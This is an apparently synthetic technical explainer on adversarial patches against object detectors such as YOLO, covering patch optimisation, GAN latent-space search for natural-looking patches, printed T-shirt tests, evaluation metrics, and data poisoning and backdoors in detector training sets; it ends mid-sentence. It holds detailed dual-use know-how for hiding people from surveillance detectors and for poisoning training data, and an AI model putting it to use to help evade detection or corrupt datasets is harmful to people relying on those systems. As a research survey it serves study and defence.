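# GAN-generated adversarial patches against object detectors, and the poisoning of synthetic training data

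## Object detectors, adversarial patches, GANs and data poisoning

An object detector is a model that draws a box around each object in an image and names its class, with a confidence score. Surveillance systems use detectors to find people, and autonomous vehicles use them to find pedestrians and other cars. An adversarial patch is a bounded region of an image, digital or printed, that an attacker has optimised to make a model err. A detector can miss a person who holds a piece of cardboard printed with such a patch in front of their body. Generative adversarial networks (GANs), a family of image generators, can make a patch look like an ordinary picture, such as a dog or a flower. A patch or hidden trigger in training images can also affect detectors later trained on them. Some of those images may be synthetic, meaning that a person or program rendered them, composited them or produced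 them with a generative model.

### From an image to a set of boxes

The YOLO detectors are a convenient example because several patch attacks target them. *You Only Look Once* (Redmon, Divvala and colleagues, 2015) introduced the design, in which a single neural network maps the whole image to all its boxes in one pass. The original version divides the image into a 7 × 7 grid, and each cell predicts two boxes, which makes 98 candidates per image. Each candidate has a position, a width, a height and a confidence value. Each cell also predicts a probability for every class, assuming the cell contains an object. Multiplying a box's confidence by its cell's class probabilities gives the box a score for each class, such as "person" or "car".

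Later versions of YOLO produce more candidates. Thys, Van Ranst and Goedemé (2019), in *Fooling automated surveillance cameras*, describe the output of YOLOv2, the version they attacked. The output grid has a resolution 32 times lower than the input image, and each cell has five "anchor points", i.e. five candidate boxes of different proportions, so an input of 416 × 416 pixels yields 13 × 13 × 5 = 845 candidates. Each candidate has four numbers for the box, one objectness score (the probability that the box contains any object) and one score per class.

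Most of these candidates are empty or redundant, and two further steps remove them. *A Comprehensive Review of YOLO Architectures in Computer Vision* (Terven and Cordova-Esparza, 2023) describes both. The program first discards every box whose confidence falls below a threshold. It then applies non-maximum suppression, which keeps the highest-scoring box, deletes every other box that overlaps it too much, and repeats this with the highest-scoring box still left until it has processed them all. Overlap is measured by intersection over union (IoU), the area two boxes share divided by the total area they cover.

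A hiding attack exploits the threshold. Suppose a candidate box over a pedestrian has an objectness of 0.9 and a person score of 0.8, which gives a product of 0.72, and the operator has set the threshold at 0.4. If a patch lowers the objectness to 0.3, the product falls to 0.24 and the program discards the box, even if the box is still in the right place and "person" is still its best class.

Lowering the score of one box is usually not enough, though. A detector typically produces several overlapping candidate boxes for a pedestrian, and suppression would normally delete the weaker ones as duplicates of the best. If the best box is gone, a weaker one with a score of 0.6 can remain. The attacker has to push the score of every candidate around the person below the threshold, which is one reason detectors are harder to fool than classifiers, the simpler models that assign one label to a whole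 image.

### How an attacker optimises a patch

Early adversarial examples changed every pixel of an image by a tiny amount, which nobody can do to a physical scene in front of a camera. In *Adversarial Patch*, Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017) instead trained one conspicuous sticker to fool image classifiers in any scene. In their demonstration, the classifier VGG16 labelled a photograph of a tabletop as "banana" with 97% confidence, then as "toaster" with 99% confidence after they placed the sticker on the table. *DPatch* (2018) applied patches to object detectors, and the following year Thys and colleagues used a patch to hide people from a detector. Earlier physical attacks on detectors had mostly targeted stop signs, which all have the same shape and similar colours, whereas people differ in clothing, size and pose.

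A patch that works in one photograph often fails in the next, because the camera has moved or the light has changed. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, dealt with this by building the variation into the optimisation, a method they named expectation over transformation. The attacker optimises the average result over a chosen range of rotations, scales, lighting changes and noise, instead of the result on a single image. Brown and colleagues wrote their version as

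$$\hat{p}=\arg\max_{p}\ \mathbb{E}_{x\sim X,\;t\sim T,\;l\sim L}\big[\log \Pr(\hat{y}\mid A(p,x,l,t))\big]$$

Here *p* is the patch, *x* a training image, *t* a random transformation, *l* a location in the image and *ŷ* the class the attacker wants. The operator *A* transforms the patch and pastes it into the image. Nobody can compute the average exactly, so the program draws a new random sample at each step and follows the gradient for that sample.

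Hiding a person from a detector calls for minimising a score, and printing adds two more terms. With the averaging written out, the objective of Thys and colleagues comes to

$$\hat{p}=\arg\min_{p}\ \mathbb{E}_{x,t,l}\Big[\max_{i}\, s_i\big(A(p,x,l,t)\big)\Big]+\alpha L_{\text{nps}}(p)+\beta L_{\text{tv}}(p)$$

where *sᵢ* is the objectness of candidate box *i*. Taking the maximum deals with the runner-up problem, since the loss stays high as long as any one candidate does. The other two terms are

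$$L_{\text{nps}}=\sum_{\text{pixels } q\,\in\, p}\ \min_{c\in C}|q-c| \qquad\quad L_{\text{tv}}=\sum_{u,v}\sqrt{(p_{u+1,v}-p_{u,v})^2+(p_{u,v+1}-p_{u,v})^2}$$

The non-printability score, *L*ₙₚₛ, adds up how far each pixel lies from the nearest colour in *C*, the set of colours a printer can reproduce. Total variation, *L*ₜᵥ, adds up the differences between each pixel, at row *u* and column *v*, and its neighbours in the next row and column. Smooth patches therefore score lower than noisy ones, which helps because fine noise tends to be lost in printing and photographing. The weights α and β are set by trial and error. Most physical attacks fit this pattern, which *Physical Adversarial Attacks for Surveillance* (Nguyen, Fernando and colleagues, 2023) reduces to an expected task loss plus a physical loss.

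Thys and colleagues started with a patch of random pixels. They ran YOLOv2 on pedestrian photographs from the Inria dataset to find the people, then pasted the current patch onto each person after randomly rotating it by up to 20 degrees, randomly rescaling it, adding noise, and changing its brightness and contrast. They ran the detector again and used backpropagation (the same gradient calculation that trains a network) to work out how to change each pixel of the patch to lower the remaining objectness. They kept the detector's weights frozen.

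At a threshold of 0.4, the finished patch cut recall, the share of people found, from 100% to 26.46%. The starting figure is 100% by construction because the reference boxes came from the same detector, so a square of random noise is a better baseline. The noise cut recall only to 87.14%. Minimising the person score alone was much less effective than the finished patch, leaving recall at 77.58%, partly because that approach tends to make the detector classify the person as something else. One patch trained on class scores came to look like a teddy bear, and the detector labelled it as one.

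These figures are all for digital patches. They also filmed people holding a printed version, about 40 cm square, and judged that it worked "quite well", but did not count detections. They report that it did poorly against Faster R-CNN, a detector of a different design that first proposes regions and then classifies them.

The range of transformations determines what a patch can withstand. Thys and colleagues always placed their patch at the centre of the person, and most of the failures they saw in the test images occurred when it was off centre. However, Athalye and colleagues found that the more kinds of variation an adversarial image must survive, the larger the visible change it generally needs. Some conditions are also hard to simulate. Nguyen and colleagues list the fine detail lost in printing, the bending of a moving body, and surveillance systems with several cameras at different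 distances and angles.

### Generative adversarial networks

The objective above does not favour pictures that a passer-by would recognise. Brown and colleagues tried simply holding the patch close to a chosen starting picture, and a tie-dye version kept much of its effect. GANs offer a more general way to make patches recognisable.

Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, the taxonomy of attacks published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), define a GAN as two neural networks in a zero-sum game, so that one network's gain is the other's loss. The generator *G* turns a list of random numbers *z* into an image. The discriminator *D* takes an image and outputs the probability that it is a real one from the training set. The standard objective is

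$$\min_{G}\ \max_{D}\ \ \mathbb{E}_{x\sim \text{data}}\big[\log D(x)\big]+\mathbb{E}_{z}\big[\log\big(1-D(G(z))\big)\big]$$

Training alternates between the two networks. An update to *D* raises the whole expression by moving *D*(*x*) towards 1 on real images and *D*(*G*(*z*)) towards 0 on generated ones. An update to *G* lowers the second term by changing the images so that *D* gives them a higher probability of being real. If training reaches its theoretical end point, the generated images have the same statistics as the real ones, and *D*'s best output is 0.5 for both.

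After training, the generator can run without the discriminator. Its input *z*, called the latent vector, is a list of numbers, often 100 to 500 long, and each vector yields one image. Small changes to the vector usually produce small changes in the image, such as a slightly different breed of dog. The generator is differentiable, so an attacker can pass a gradient from a detector's score back through the image to the vector, and adjust the vector instead of the pixels.

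Limiting the search to images that a generator can produce excludes most possible arrangements of pixels. The best patch within that limit can at most match the best unrestricted patch in its effect on the detector's score, and may well have less effect. Only experiments can determine how much effect an attacker loses by making the patch look natural.

### Measuring the damage

Two figures recur in these experiments, and they can differ sharply. The first, mean average precision (mAP), summarises how accurate a detector is. Precision is the share of its boxes that are correct, and recall is the share of real objects that it finds. A box counts as correct if it has the right class and its intersection over union (IoU) with the true box exceeds a set value, often 0.5. Lowering the confidence threshold usually raises recall and lowers precision. Average precision (AP) is the area under the precision-recall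 curve for one class, and mAP is the mean AP over all classes. Terven and Cordova-Esparza point out that the two standard benchmarks compute mAP differently. PASCAL VOC has 20 classes and samples the curve at 11 points, while COCO has 80 classes, samples it at 101 points and also averages over ten IoU values from 0.5 to 0.95. Their mAP values are therefore hard to compare.

Attack success rate (ASR) is the share of attempts that cause the error the attacker intended. Studies differ in how they define an attempt and the error.

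In a hypothetical test set with four people, a detector returns three correct boxes with confidence 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, returns one false box at 0.7, and misses the fourth person. Its AP for "person" is about 0.69. If its AP for "car", the only other class, is 0.91, its mAP is 0.80. When each person wears a patch, the confidence of the boxes at 0.9 and 0.8 drops to 0.3 and 0.2, and the other boxes don't change.

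| | Without patch | With patch |
|---|---|---|
| People found at a threshold of 0.5 | 3 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| AP for "person" | 0.69 | 0.56 |
| mAP over both classes | 0.80 | 0.74 |

At the working threshold, the detector now misses two of the three people it had found, an ASR of 67%. mAP falls by only six points because it covers all confidence thresholds, so the low-confidence boxes at 0.3 and 0.2 still count, and because it averages in the "car" class, which the attack did not affect. Dividing by all four people, and so counting the one the detector had already missed as a success, would give an ASR of 75% for the same attack.

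Published success rates also depend on how success is defined. Athalye and colleagues 3D-printed a turtle with a texture optimised to make a classifier label it a rifle, and photographed it 100 times. The classifier labelled it "rifle" in 82% of the photographs, another wrong class in 16%, and "turtle" in 2%. The success rate is 82% if the attacker needs the label "rifle" and 98% if any wrong label counts. The results of Thys and colleagues can also be expressed as an ASR. Their patch hid 73.5% of the people the detector had found, but unoptimised random noise hid 12.9%.

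### Evasion and poisoning

Vassilev and colleagues class the attacks described so far as evasion, because they leave a trained detector unchanged and alter what the camera records. They call an attack white-box if the attacker has full knowledge of the system, and black-box if the attacker has little or none, though the attacker may be able to submit inputs and read the outputs. Thys and colleagues' attack was white-box because it needed YOLOv2's gradients. Black-box attackers commonly optimise the patch on a model they have and hope that it transfers to the target.

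Data poisoning takes place earlier, during training. The attacker inserts or alters part of the training set, and the share of altered samples is called the poisoning rate. The NIST taxonomy classifies poisoning by purpose. Availability poisoning degrades the model on all inputs, targeted poisoning changes its output on a few chosen samples, and backdoor poisoning plants a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen pattern, called the trigger.

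The standard example of a backdoor is BadNets, a 2017 attack on image classifiers that Vassilev and colleagues describe. Its inventors added a small patch to some training images and relabeled those images as a target class. The trained classifier then assigned that class to any image with the patch.

Availability poisoning tends to be easy to notice because it lowers ordinary accuracy. A backdoored detector can keep a normal mAP because the clean test images do not contain the trigger, so a good benchmark score is not evidence that a backdoor is absent. However, a backdoor attack requires more access, since the attacker must control some of the training data to plant the behaviour and the later input to trigger it.

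Triggers and adversarial patches are easy to confuse because either can be a printed square worn on the chest. An adversarial patch is optimised to exploit a weakness in a model that has already been trained. A trigger needs no optimisation and can be as plain as a white square, because the model was trained to associate it with a particular outcome.

In clean-label poisoning, the attacker alters images but cannot change their labels, which stay correct. Vassilev and colleagues consider this the more realistic threat, because labelling is often outside the attacker's control, and note that clean-label backdoors typically need more poisoned samples. An object detector's labels include boxes as well as class names, so an attacker who controls the labels can also delete a box or draw one around nothing, as in the BadDet attacks.

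### From a patch to a corrupted detector

An adversarial patch can end up in the training data of a later object detector. An attacker may plant it there, a collector may gather photographs in which it happens to appear, or a compromised generator may produce synthetic images that contain it. Hershkovitz (2026), in *Data Poisoning Primer*, a memorandum for Israel's Institute for National Security Studies, argues that an attacker may never have to break into anything, since it can be enough to leave corrupted material where future systems are likely to collect it. The memorandum's four leading cases are a chatbot, web-scale datasets, a propaganda network and a drug-dosing model, so its argument still needs evidence from object detectors.

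Whether the learning step does harm depends heavily on the labels. Training on images of people with patches and correct boxes around them amounts to adversarial training, which Vassilev and colleagues list among the more resilient defences against evasion. If the boxes are missing, the same images train the detector to treat a person with a patch as background. Boxes could be missing even if no attacker interferes with the labelling, because a team that labels new footage with an existing detector would get no box for anyone the patch hides from it.

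Defences can act at several stages. An operator can look for patches in the live image or train a detector to withstand them, and a developer can screen the training data before use or inspect the finished model for a backdoor. Experiments usually test one or two of these stages at a time. A high success rate for a printed patch is therefore evidence about evasion, but it does not show whether the same patch would corrupt a detector trained on pictures of it.

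## Searching a pretrained GAN for a patch that hides people

The patch that Thys and colleagues optimised pixel by pixel hid people from YOLOv2, but its bright, abstract pattern was easy for a passer-by to notice. Hu, Kung and colleagues (2021), in *Naturalistic Physical Adversarial Patch for Object Detectors*, looked for patches that resemble ordinary pictures, mostly of animals. They took a generator already trained on photographs and, without changing it, searched its latent vectors for one whose image makes a detector miss people. Other researchers train the GAN and the patch together, which takes more work.

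This approach prompted several more GAN-based methods, according to *BadPatch* (2024), which presents a later attack of the same kind. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (Zheng, Sun and colleagues, 2025) divides hiding attacks into those that optimise pixels and those that use a generator. A 2026 test of printed patches on stop signs also used Hu and colleagues' method.

### From latent vector to detector and back

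Most of the results come from BigGAN, a generator trained on the ImageNet collection of labelled photographs. Its latent vector *z* has 120 numbers, and its output is a colour image of 128 × 128 pixels. BigGAN also takes a class as input, which Hu and colleagues usually set to "dog" and then kept fixed. The search begins with a random *z* drawn from a standard normal distribution, and repeats five steps:

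1. The generator turns *z* into a patch, *P* = *G*(*z*).
2. The program uses the detector to find the people in a batch of training photographs, and pastes *P* over each person's clothing. The patch takes up about 20% of the person's box.
3. The detector runs again on the altered photographs, and the program calculates a loss from its output.
4. Backpropagation carries the gradient of that loss back through the detector, the pasted patch and the generator to *z*.
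5. The optimiser changes *z* slightly. The weights of the detector and the generator stay frozen.

The loss has two terms:

$$L(z)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\max_{j}\big[D^{\text{obj}}_{j}(I'_i)\,D^{\text{cls}}_{j}(I'_i)\big]+\lambda_{\text{tv}}\,L_{\text{tv}}(G(z))$$

Here *I′ᵢ* is the *i*-th altered photograph in a batch of *N*. For each candidate box *j*, the program multiplies the objectness by the probability of "person" and keeps only the highest product in each photograph. The gradient therefore comes from one box per photograph at a time, and switches to another as soon as the first no longer has the highest product. The second term is the same total variation as before, with a weight of 0.1. The loss has no non-printability term.

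Faster R-CNN scores its boxes in two stages, so Hu and colleagues adapted the loss for it. They kept the boxes that the classifier labelled "person" and minimised the highest region-proposal score among them.

The attack is white-box because step 4 needs the detector's gradients. *Patch of Invisibility* (2023), a later black-box attack, uses an evolution strategy to search a GAN's latent space without the detector's gradients.

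### Why the patch still looks like a dog

A 128 × 128 colour image contains 49,152 values. Pixel optimisation can change each of them separately, and usually produces a pattern that doesn't resemble anything. The latent search can change only 120 numbers, each of which alters the whole picture in a way the generator learned from photographs. One number might shift the dog's pose and another the background colour. The search moves from one dog picture to another until it finds one that lowers the detector's score.

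This only works for latent vectors similar to those the generator received in training. In a standard normal distribution, about 99.7% of values lie between −3 and 3. If the gradient pushes *z* far outside that range, the image may no longer look real, because the generator was not trained on such inputs.

A patch made with a pretrained generator can stop showing a recognizable image. In *Feasibility of Inconspicuous GAN-generated Adversarial Patches against Object Detection*, Pavlitskaya, Codău and Zöllner (2022) searched the latent space of BigGAN, set to produce daisies. After 7,000 epochs the patch was completely black, though it still hid a nearby person from YOLOv3. When they randomly varied the patch's brightness and contrast during the search, it showed flowers again.

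Hu and colleagues deal with the problem by clipping the latent vector. After each step, they reset any number above a limit *τ* to *τ*, and any number below −*τ* to −*τ*:

$$z_t=\kappa\big(z_{t-1}-\eta\,\nabla_z L\big),\qquad \kappa(z)_k=\min\big(\max(z_k,-\tau),\,\tau\big)$$

where *η* is the step size. (The published equation has a plus sign before the gradient, but minimising the loss requires a minus.)

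A low *τ* keeps the vector close to the origin, where realistic images are more likely, but it also removes candidates from the search, some of which may be stronger patches. A high *τ* has the opposite effect. The default was 50, which is fifty standard deviations from the mean, so clipping excludes only extreme vectors. The dog's appearance is therefore probably due more to the generator and the fixed class than to clipping.

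To test the trade-off, Hu and colleagues made five patches whose latent vectors had different maximum values, and asked ten people to rank them by naturalness. The detector's mAP was lower for patches ranked less natural. Five patches and ten raters are enough to suggest the direction of this relationship, but not to estimate how much mAP changes with naturalness.

Their explanation is that a detector trained on a large dataset has already learned to ignore most of the variation in real scenes, including pictures on clothing. Strong patches rely on patterns the detector responds to by accident. The closer a patch comes to a natural image, the more it resembles what the detector has learned to ignore.

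### One update with invented numbers

The following simplified example uses two latent numbers and a patch of two grey pixels, with *τ* = 2 and a step size of 1. All figures are illustrative.

The generator turns the current latent vector, (0.50, 1.95), into two pixels with brightness 0.60 and 0.40. The strongest box in the photograph has an objectness of 0.9 and a "person" probability of 0.8, so the detection loss is 0.72. Total variation is the difference between the two pixels, 0.20, and adds 0.02 after weighting. The total loss is 0.74.

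Backpropagation through the detector gives a gradient of (0.5, −0.4) for the two pixels. Brightening the first pixel would raise the detector's score for the person, and brightening the second would lower it. Total variation adds (0.1, −0.1), because it falls as the two pixels become more alike, so the total gradient is (0.6, −0.5).

The attacker can't change the pixels directly, so the gradient has to pass through the generator as well. Suppose that a small increase in the first latent number changes the pixels by 0.2 and −0.1 times that increase, and that the factors for the second latent number are 0.1 and 0.3. The chain rule gives

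$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_1}=0.2(0.6)+(-0.1)(-0.5)=0.17,\qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial z_2}=0.1(0.6)+0.3(-0.5)=-0.09$$

Subtracting this gradient moves the latent vector to (0.33, 2.04). The second number is over the limit, so clipping resets it to 2.00. The new pixels are about 0.571 and 0.432, and the person's score falls from 0.72 to about 0.693. Without clipping, it would have fallen to about 0.690, so the limit slightly weakened the attack in this step.

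Two latent numbers are enough to control two pixels, but the real attack uses 120 to control 49,152 values, so the generator usually can't make the exact change indicated by the pixel gradient. Instead, the optimiser makes the nearest change that still produces a picture of a dog. Hu and colleagues repeated this for 1,000 passes through the training photographs, using the optimiser Adam, which adjusts the step size for each latent number.

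### Digital results

Hu and colleagues trained and tested most of their patches on the Inria pedestrian dataset, using 614 photographs for training and 288 for testing. The oldest of the six detectors, Faster R-CNN, dates from 2015, and the newest, YOLOv4 and its tiny version, date from 2020. The results therefore show how 2021 patches performed on the detectors of that time.

The ground truth is each detector's own boxes on the unaltered photographs, as in the tests by Thys and colleagues, so mAP without a patch is 100% by definition. The attack targets only the "person" class, so the mAP figures are in effect the AP for that class. An mAP of 10% does not mean that the detector found one person in ten.

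The table shows mAP in per cent, and a lower figure means a stronger attack. The pixel-optimised patch is by Thys and colleagues.

| Detector under test | GAN patch trained on the same detector | GAN patch trained on YOLOv2 | Pixel-optimised patch trained on YOLOv2 | Plain grey square |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv2 | 12.06 | 12.06 | 2.13 | 72.66 |
| YOLOv3 | 34.93 | 43.50 | 22.51 | 74.17 |
| YOLOv3-tiny | 10.02 | 32.12 | 8.74 | 67.52 |
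| YOLOv4 | 22.63 | 50.56 | 12.89 | 66.52 |
| YOLOv4-tiny | 8.67 | 24.89 | 3.25 | 64.74 |
| Faster R-CNN | 42.47 | 52.54 | 39.41 | 61.54 |

The grey square is a useful comparison because covering part of a person already makes detection harder. It lowered mAP to between 62% and 74% without any optimisation. On Faster R-CNN, the GAN patch lowered mAP from 100% to 42.47%, and the grey square alone produced about two thirds of that drop. A square of random noise had less effect, leaving mAP at 73.00%. On YOLOv4-tiny, the GAN patch had a much larger effect than the grey square, lowering mAP to 8.67% rather than 64.74%.

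The pixel-optimised patch beat every GAN patch on every detector, even where the GAN patch was trained on the detector under test and the pixel-optimised one was not. The gap is widest when patches are tested on detectors they were not trained on. Of the two patches trained on YOLOv2, the GAN patch lowered the average mAP of the other five detectors to 41%, while the pixel-optimised patch lowered it to 17%.

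Some GAN patches hardly transferred to Faster R-CNN. The patch trained on YOLOv4-tiny left the detector's mAP at 59.97%, compared with 61.54% for the grey square. A patch trained on three YOLO versions together did no better, at 61.28%. On YOLOv2, one of the three, this combined patch left mAP at 49.42%, about four times the figure for the patch trained on YOLOv2 alone.

Hu and colleagues also tested Universal Physical Camouflage, a 2020 attack that keeps a patch looking natural by limiting how far its pixels can differ from a starting picture. Although that patch was trained on Faster R-CNN, it left the detector's mAP at 61.87%, which made it slightly less effective than the grey square. The GAN patches were much more effective than this earlier attack.

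The best-known figure, 8.67% on YOLOv4-tiny, came from a favourable starting point. *Supplemental Materials for Naturalistic Physical Adversarial Patch for Object Detectors* (2021) reports three searches from different random vectors, with a mean of 14.95% and a standard deviation of 4.44 points. The 8.67% patch was one of the three, so the other two averaged about 18%. The lower figure is relevant to security because an attacker can run the search many times and keep the best patch, but it is a poor guide to what a single search will produce.

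Starting points also complicate the test on a second dataset, MPII, which contains people running, walking and dancing. The patch trained on Inria reduced YOLOv4-tiny's mAP on MPII to 0.51%, whereas the patch trained on MPII reduced it only to 7.92%. Hu and colleagues used different starting points for the two patches, so the difference may have little to do with the training photographs.

The choice of picture also mattered. A peacock patch left YOLOv4-tiny's mAP at 25.16%, while three anime faces from StyleGAN2, which has a 512-number latent vector and higher resolution, left it between 34% and 40%. A larger latent vector and a sharper image evidently don't guarantee a stronger attack.

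Patch size had an even larger effect. In this test, YOLOv4-tiny's AP fell from 74.60% with the patch at 0.1 of the person's box to 17.27% at 0.2 and 1.64% at 0.3. At the usual 0.2, people who filled more than a fifth of the photograph were harder to hide than smaller ones, with an AP of 27.59% against 16.91%.

Lin, Chu and colleagues (2023), in *Diffusion to Confusion*, later tested the patch trained on YOLOv4-tiny against three detectors that weren't in the original tests. With the patch, mAP was 38.19% on YOLOv5s, 29.20% on YOLOv7-tiny and 55.85% on Deformable DETR, a transformer-based detector. With an unoptimised generated picture, it was 74.38%, 59.10% and 68.49%. The optimisation therefore clearly helped against detectors not used in training, though much less against Deformable DETR. The pixel-optimised patch was stronger on all three, but only by about four points on YOLOv5s.

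### Printed on a T-shirt

For the physical test, Hu and colleagues printed the YOLOv4-tiny patch on a cotton T-shirt at 40 × 30 cm. They filmed the wearer next to someone in an ordinary shirt, about two metres from a 720p webcam, while both stepped back and forth and from side to side. They then ran YOLOv4-tiny on the video and measured recall for each person.

The detector always found the person in the ordinary shirt. Recall for the person wearing the patch was 23.80% in a laboratory, 24.49% in a living room and 38.46% in a hallway. Outdoors it was 44.33% on a balcony and 43.14% on grass. The paper's text gives the indoor result as approximately 23.80%, which is the lowest of the three rooms; their average is about 29%.

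A second set of recordings in the *Supplemental Materials* was less favourable to the attacker. Recall for a wearer facing the camera was 38.9% indoors and 50.5% outdoors. When the wearer turned their body, it rose to 48.2% indoors and 82.4% outdoors. Surveillance cameras seldom see people only from the front, so the 82.4% figure is probably more realistic for an attacker.

These tests show that a GAN patch can still work when printed and filmed at close range, but they cover only the detector the patch was trained on. Hu and colleagues also do not report recall for a shirt with an unoptimised picture of a dog. That control would show how much of the effect comes from having any large picture on the chest.

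In digital tests, Hu and colleagues rotated, shifted, creased, blurred and partly covered the patches. Applying the same changes during the search did little to make the patches withstand them. With all the changes applied at once, mAP was 63.37% for a patch trained without them and 60.44% for a patch trained with them, so neither hid people well. On patches rotated in the plane of the image, mAP was 13.42% without rotation during training and 10.16% with it, but this improvement may be chance. Over three starting points, the averages were 19.16% and 17.46%, with standard deviations of more than four points.

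### Human ratings

Hu and colleagues ran two surveys of 24 people each, asking which pictures looked natural. In the paper's examples from the first survey, 66.7% of participants called one GAN patch natural and 75.0% called another natural, compared with 50.0% for a patch that Wu, Lim and colleagues published in 2020 and 8.3% for a patch by Thys and colleagues. The second survey mixed GAN patches with real images. All of its participants called a real picture of a dog natural, and 62.5% said the same of a generated one.

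When Lin and colleagues asked 114 participants, only 14.03% of votes rated the patch by Hu and colleagues as natural, far lower than in the earlier result. The patch by Thys and colleagues again scored lower, at 2.63%, while Lin and colleagues' own patch scored 69.29% and a real image nearly 100%.

Part of the difference may come from the survey design. Lin and colleagues first showed participants examples of what they meant by a natural patch, and the newer, sharper pictures may have made a slightly distorted dog look worse. They were also promoting a rival method, although one of them, Jun-Cheng Chen, co-wrote both papers. Naturalness scores are best compared within a single survey.

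Neither survey tested whether people would notice the patch in use. Participants saw the pictures on a screen and knew they were judging naturalness. A guard might ignore a slightly odd dog on a T-shirt, and a picture that looks like a real photograph could still attract attention if it is large and badly placed.

### What the natural appearance costs

A search limited to a generator's images cannot beat the best unrestricted patch, and the results above show roughly how much weaker the limit makes the attack. Averaged over the six detectors in the table, mAP was 22% for GAN patches trained on the detector under test and 15% for the single pixel-optimised patch, compared with 68% for the grey square. The restricted attack kept most of its strength when the attacker had access to the detector, but much less when the patch was transferred to a different detector.

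Pavlitskaya and colleagues found a similar order when they made a daisy patch with Hu and colleagues' published code and tested it on YOLOv3. They placed one patch at a fixed position in each photograph, where it could affect anything nearby. AP for "person" was 80.3% with no patch, 55.2% with a black square, 40.4% with the daisy and 28.4% with a pixel-optimised patch. They caution that this isn't a direct comparison with the original results, because Hu and colleagues designed their patches to sit on a person's clothing. The test set also had only 45 photographs.

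There is good evidence that the search missed the best image the generator can make, so the gap between the two kinds of patch probably overstates the effect of the restriction itself. The patch trained on YOLOv3-tiny reduced YOLOv3's mAP to 28.81%, while the patch trained on YOLOv3 itself reduced it only to 34.93%. Both came from BigGAN, so the search on YOLOv3 missed a better patch in the same latent space. The spread between starting points suggests the same problem.

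Better searching would not remove the limit, however. Hu and colleagues suspect that the latent space may be too small to contain a patch that withstands every transformation, which would explain their poor results when they combined all the transformations. Guesmi, Ding and colleagues (2023) make the same criticism in *DAP*, and argue that it is hard to find a GAN patch that is effective, inconspicuous and robust at the same time. They were introducing a competing method, but the transformation tests also support their criticism.

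How much strength a patch loses by looking realistic also depends on the generator. Lin and colleagues used a diffusion model instead of a GAN and matched the GAN patch on YOLOv4-tiny, with an mAP of 8.45%, while scoring far better for naturalness. Attackers may therefore be able to make patches more realistic without weakening them by switching to a better generator, even though any single generator forces a trade-off between realism and strength.

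## Training a GAN and a patch together

An attacker can search a pretrained generator for a patch without changing its weights, or train the generator and the patch together so that the detector's errors also influence which pictures the generator can make. Pavlitskaya and colleagues compared the two approaches on YOLOv3, in the same experiments that produced the daisy patches. They set a harder task than Hu and colleagues had, because one patch at a fixed position had to suppress detection of all the objects around it, including those it did not touch. They favoured the pretrained GAN, but their comparison supports that conclusion less strongly than it first appears to.

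### PS-GAN, a method for classifiers

Joint training began with attacks on other kinds of model. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Perceptual-Sensitive GAN for Generating Adversarial Patches*, introduced PS-GAN to fool image classifiers, mainly for traffic signs. Its generator starts from a "seed patch", such as a hand-drawn scrawl, and redraws it as an adversarial patch that should still pass for a scrawl. A separate attention model estimates which part of the image matters most to classification, and the program pastes the patch there. The training objective is

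$$\min_G\max_D\ L_{\text{GAN}}+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{\delta}\lVert G(\delta)-\delta\rVert_2+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{x,\delta}\big[\log P_F(y\mid\tilde{x})\big]$$

where *δ* is the seed patch, *x̃* is the image with the new patch in place, and *P_F*(*y* | *x̃*) is the probability that the target classifier *F* gives to the correct class. The first term is the usual GAN objective, except that the discriminator compares whole images with and without a patch. The second term keeps the new patch close to the seed, and the third lowers the classifier's confidence in the right answer. In each round, the discriminator gets several updates and the generator gets one. The classifier stays frozen, unlike in *Vax-a-Net* (2020), which trains a classifier alongside a patch generator to make the classifier more robust.

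With PS-GAN, a 16 × 16 pixel patch on a 128 × 128 image, about 1.6% of the area, cut accuracy on German traffic signs from 89.5% to 12.5%. The original scrawl cut it only to 85.6%, so the optimisation caused nearly all of the drop. When Liu and colleagues loosened the limit on distortion, accuracy fell to 1.5%, but the patch looked less like a scrawl. They also stuck four printed patches on a real speed-limit sign and photographed it from one to five metres away. Accuracy was 86.7% on the bare sign and 17.2% with the patches.

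Once trained, the generator can turn a new seed into a patch in about 0.1 seconds, while optimising one patch with Brown and colleagues' method took about a minute. Training the generator can be unstable, and the supplement to *Perceptual-Sensitive GAN for Generating Adversarial Patches* lists several measures to stabilise it, including two kinds of normalisation and a gradient penalty.

It is less clear that the patches look natural. *Generating Adversarial yet Inconspicuous Patches with a Single Image* (2020) reports a survey with 102 responses, in which people marked images that seemed to contain a synthetic patch. They marked 89.90% of the images with PS-GAN patches, 93.63% of those with patches by Brown and colleagues, 36.96% of those with patches from the paper's own method, and 12.15% of the unaltered images. The participants were looking for patches, and the paper proposes a rival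 method, but PS-GAN still did only slightly better than Brown and colleagues' method, which doesn't try to hide the patch.

Pavlitskaya and colleagues also drew on PhysGAN, a 2020 attack on models that steer a car. According to the survey *Physical Adversarial Attack meets Computer Vision* (2022), PhysGAN's discriminator compares the adversarial roadside sign with the original one. Pavlitskaya and colleagues likewise gave their discriminator only the patch, not the surrounding scene.

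### Suppressing objects beside the patch

A patch on someone's chest hides part of the person and lies in the middle of the region that most affects the detector's score for them. If the patch is next to the person instead, the whole body stays visible, and the patch can affect the score only because each box's score also depends on the surrounding pixels. Such a patch may also have to suppress the detection of several objects at once, such as a car, a bicycle and three pedestrians, all at different distances.

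In *On Physical Adversarial Patches for Object Detection*, Lee and Kolter (2019) held a printed patch in front of a webcam, and YOLOv3 stopped detecting objects elsewhere in the picture. When the patch was off to one side, they had to enlarge it to suppress detections of distant objects, and it failed to suppress the detector's most confident boxes. They did not report a success rate for the printed patch.

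The loss also has to change. Hu and colleagues' loss covers only the "person" class, so it would not suppress detections of cars or bicycles. *DPatch* replaces the true labels with a single object located at the patch, and optimises the patch to bring the detector's output closer to that false label. Lee and Kolter suspect that the grid cell containing the patch then dominates the loss, so the detector can detect the patch and still find the other objects.

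They kept the true labels and maximised the detector's ordinary training loss, to which every labelled object contributes. They tested this on COCO with patches 80 to 120 pixels wide, placed at random in 416 × 416 images. YOLOv3's mAP was 55.4% without a patch, 39.6% with DPatch and 13.8% with their patch.

Pavlitskaya and colleagues instead gave the loss function an empty list of true objects, written ∅ below, so that any box with a high objectness counts as an error:

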